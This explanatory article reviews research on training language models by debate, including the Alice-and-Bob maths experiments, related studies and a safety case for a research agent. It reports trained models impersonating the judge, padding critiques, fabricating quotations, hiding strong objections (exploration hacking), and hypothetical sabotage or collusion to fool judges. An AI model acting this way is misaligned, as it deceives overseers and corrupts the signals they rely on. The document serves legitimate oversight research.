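Alice used crude tricks in the baseline. She declared problems flawed, used an authoritative tone, and wrote comments as if she were the judge or Bob, who wasn't taking part. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included such impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

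In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch, which gives 128. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon or might already have been typed, and counting those cases gives 704. Alice included approving remarks from "Bob" and "the judge" in her solution and called the problem an easy win. The judge accepted her assumption and ruled for her.

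Bob's objections could catch mistakes like this. In another problem, Alice needed a cubic equation to have three real solutions but checked only a condition on its slope, which some cubics with one real solution also meet. Bob pointed out the error in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against Alice. The impersonation disappeared under debate, though Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

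Kenton and colleagues also had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training play each other. Both improved early and had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018.

### The critic who won by writing more

The experiment worked only because the researchers limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The team report in their post on the paper that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. When Bob wins whatever Alice writes, right and wrong solutions earn her almost the same reward, so training does little to keep her solutions correct.

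The researchers fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. The limits applied only to what the judge saw, so Bob could still reason privately at any length. Results were similar at all three lengths, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

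A word limit makes it harder to expose errors that need a long explanation. Bob can point out in a sentence that Alice misread a number, but showing that a plausible lemma fails may take a counterexample and half a page of working, and a judge who sees only 150 words of it may side with Alice. The limit also addresses only one bias. Bob still wrote in bold and capitals within it, and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution as catastrophically flawed.

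Bob has an advantage partly because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for every objection he might make. Giving Alice a rebuttal could reduce this advantage. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped when the judge was weakened by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The weakened judge stayed more reliable with a critic than without one, and more reliable still when Alice could also give a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy came close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critic alone.

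The debates did not become more honest. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Alice's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. So the judge's improvement seems to have come from having two opposing accounts to check.

Training Bob to persuade the judge of the truth was hard. In a separate test, the researchers froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob. He learned to tell her right solutions from her wrong ones reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore recognize whether a solution is right and still fail to convince the judge, possibly because the judge is too hard to sway or its verdicts are too noisy.

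### Three experiments on training a critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which a model also learned mathematics from debates before a weaker judge. The model's accuracy rose, and a critic increased the gain when the weaker of two judges was used. But the judge became much less reliable after the first 50 steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

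The critic in that experiment had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in its first turn and then attacked it in its second, when nobody could reply. The results come from a single random seed, and the different kinds of training were hard to tell apart with a stronger judge.

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, asked whether the critic needs training at all. They had a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. Instead of updating any model, they then worked out what would happen if each side picked the best of several attempts, which imitates training but takes less compute.

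If a debater draws $n$ attempts at random from a pool of $N$ and keeps the one with the highest score, the attempt ranked $k$th from the bottom is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With ten draws from a pool of 50 solutions, the top solution has an 18% chance of being picked, compared with 2% for a single random draw. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, so it favours the critiques that damage a solution most.

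| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Lean proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Picking the best of several attempts |
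| Private reasoning | Yes | Yes, up to 768 tokens | None |

On the coding and proof tasks, Arcadia Alignment found that picking solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reduced the problem, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped on code and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate. The main results come from only 28 questions, and the team say they can't rule out a benefit from optimising the critic.

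This appears to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. If the critic and judge are both fixed, the solver can learn over a long training run what gets past them. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions involves much less optimisation, and it can't carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment also suggest that training the critic may start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained one.

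The contrast with Wells and colleagues probably has several causes. Their critic could write up to 768 tokens, several times the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and it had a weaker judge to persuade. Their starting model could also solve most of the problems before training. If 95% of solutions are right, Bob has a real error to find in only one debate out of 20, rather than the six he would have if 70% were right, and nearly all the extra reward he can earn comes from misleading the judge. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say which mattered most.

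Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, though Wells and colleagues think it was part of the problem. Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, and the judge stayed reliable with a word limit.

### How accurate do verdicts need to be?

A model can learn from a judge who rejects most correct solutions, because training depends on how much more a right answer is rewarded than a wrong one. Suppose 75% of solutions are right, and a hostile critic leads the judge to accept only 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Only 32% of the verdicts are correct, but right solutions are five times as likely to be rewarded, so training still favours them. Under OpenTrust, by contrast, the verdicts were mostly accurate but gave the system no incentive to favour the truth.

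High accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful training signal. But the signal has to remain useful as the model changes. A preference for, say, confident language could easily outweigh a judge's small preference for right answers, and Alice would then learn to sound confident instead of learning mathematics.

Developers who want to rely on the trained model need more than a useful signal. Buhl and colleagues, at UK AISI, set out what else would have to be true in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

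1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The errors that remain are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The judge matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare a real debate with an imaginary one in which the debaters make every possible argument and the judge rules on every branch. The real debate has to reach nearly the same answers as the imaginary one, and those answers have to be mostly true.

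That in turn requires that people make no large systematic errors in their judging, and that the AI system that imitates them to produce enough verdicts for training makes none either. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out. They suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields like mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to other questions and that it's hard to say how much error is acceptable. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

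The judge's errors also affect the third and fourth claims. Continued training uses the same kind of verdicts, so a bias that the developers missed the first time will still be there. The fourth claim depends on the error rate that the earlier claims are supposed to guarantee.

Buhl and colleagues give a rough formula for how far the system's results could fall short of a fully aligned system's:

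$$O\!\left(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the most damage one decision can do, $k$ is the delay before the model is retrained, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains after training. The $\sqrt{T}$ term is the damage from mistakes that further training corrects, and the other term is the damage from mistakes it doesn't. With $k=10$ and $\varepsilon'=1\%$, ignoring constants, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. After 100 million, the uncorrected mistakes do ten times as much damage as the corrected ones. An error rate that looks harmless in a short trial may therefore be the main risk in long use, unless each decision can do very little damage.

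That is why the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where serious harm would take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs five bad ones to sabotage the research. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the agent has about a 0.4% chance of taking at least five bad ones. If each has a 0.5% chance, that rises to about 56%.

However, a system trying to cause harm wouldn't spread its errors at random. An average of 0.1% over 100 runs would allow 99 faultless runs and one with 100 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error could do, and they rely on resetting the data centre to stop one run from coordinating with another. But a model that could recognise an especially important run might not need to coordinate. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on errors within any single run, not just on the average across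 runs.

### What the safety case needs besides a good judge

Training can fail even with perfect verdicts if the model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, because training then never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might know a strong objection to Alice's research and never use it. Developers could test Alice by training Bob further while leaving her unchanged. If her reward hardly fell, she was probably already performing close to her best. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they regard as a major gap.

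The sketch also assumes that prover-estimator debate can handle obfuscated arguments, but Guan and Hou have tested this method only with small models. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

Kenton and colleagues' results provide some evidence for the first claim, since Alice and Bob both stopped improving and didn't cycle. They give little evidence about whether either debater was holding back. Even at its peak, Alice got about a quarter of the problems wrong, which is more than the second claim allows. Most of those errors probably reflect a lack of ability, since training on the true answers left nearly as many. But the safety case counts any wrong answer as a failure of honesty, so it would need questions that the model can nearly always answer correctly when it tries.

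The choice of mathematics is another limit. A judge can often check an objection to a calculation, but an objection to a research plan may be a matter of taste. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on such questions. Their judge and debaters were also similar models, and a person overseeing a far more capable system might be fooled in different ways. Elasky and colleagues report that in a 2025 comparison of debate with three other oversight games, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

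### Does the critic have to be honest?

One objection to debate is that it seems to assume what it is meant to achieve. If developers could give Bob the goal of finding the truth, they could give Alice the same goal and skip the debate. The usual reply is that nobody needs that goal, because the game is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy. The theorems only partly support this reply, since they mostly show that honesty can always win and leave open whether another strategy can win too. Reinforcement learning also may not find the honest strategy even when it exists.

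Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows how little effect an instruction has compared with a reward. After training, Bob behaved the same way whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice.

The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and hide the mistake, she did so at first, and once wrote in her solution that she was supposed to be wrong. With training, she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The same happened without a critic, although the judge was again more reliable with debate. The researchers call this a mild test because a model that learned to deceive during training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

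Kenton and colleagues accept in their post that Bob may lie, and compare him to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's conduct matters only through its effect on her. On this view, the critic's bluffs in Wells and colleagues' experiment were a problem only to the extent that they worsened the training signal.

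That defence is reasonable if Alice and Bob are separate models, but in these experiments they were the same model. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards partly because a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat on others. A model rewarded for fabricating quotations as Bob might become more willing to do so as Alice. Alice's mathematics answers showed no sign of this, but a true-or-false check on the final answer wouldn't detect most kinds of dishonesty. Giving Bob his own model would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

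The defence also assumes that Bob is trying to win. If both debaters were already misaligned, they could agree to fool the judge, for instance by having Bob raise only weak objections. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they couldn't weigh objections that neither debater raised. Kenton and colleagues say that debate training has to begin while the models are still unlikely to collude, and that developers could later run full debates from time to time to look for bad behaviour.
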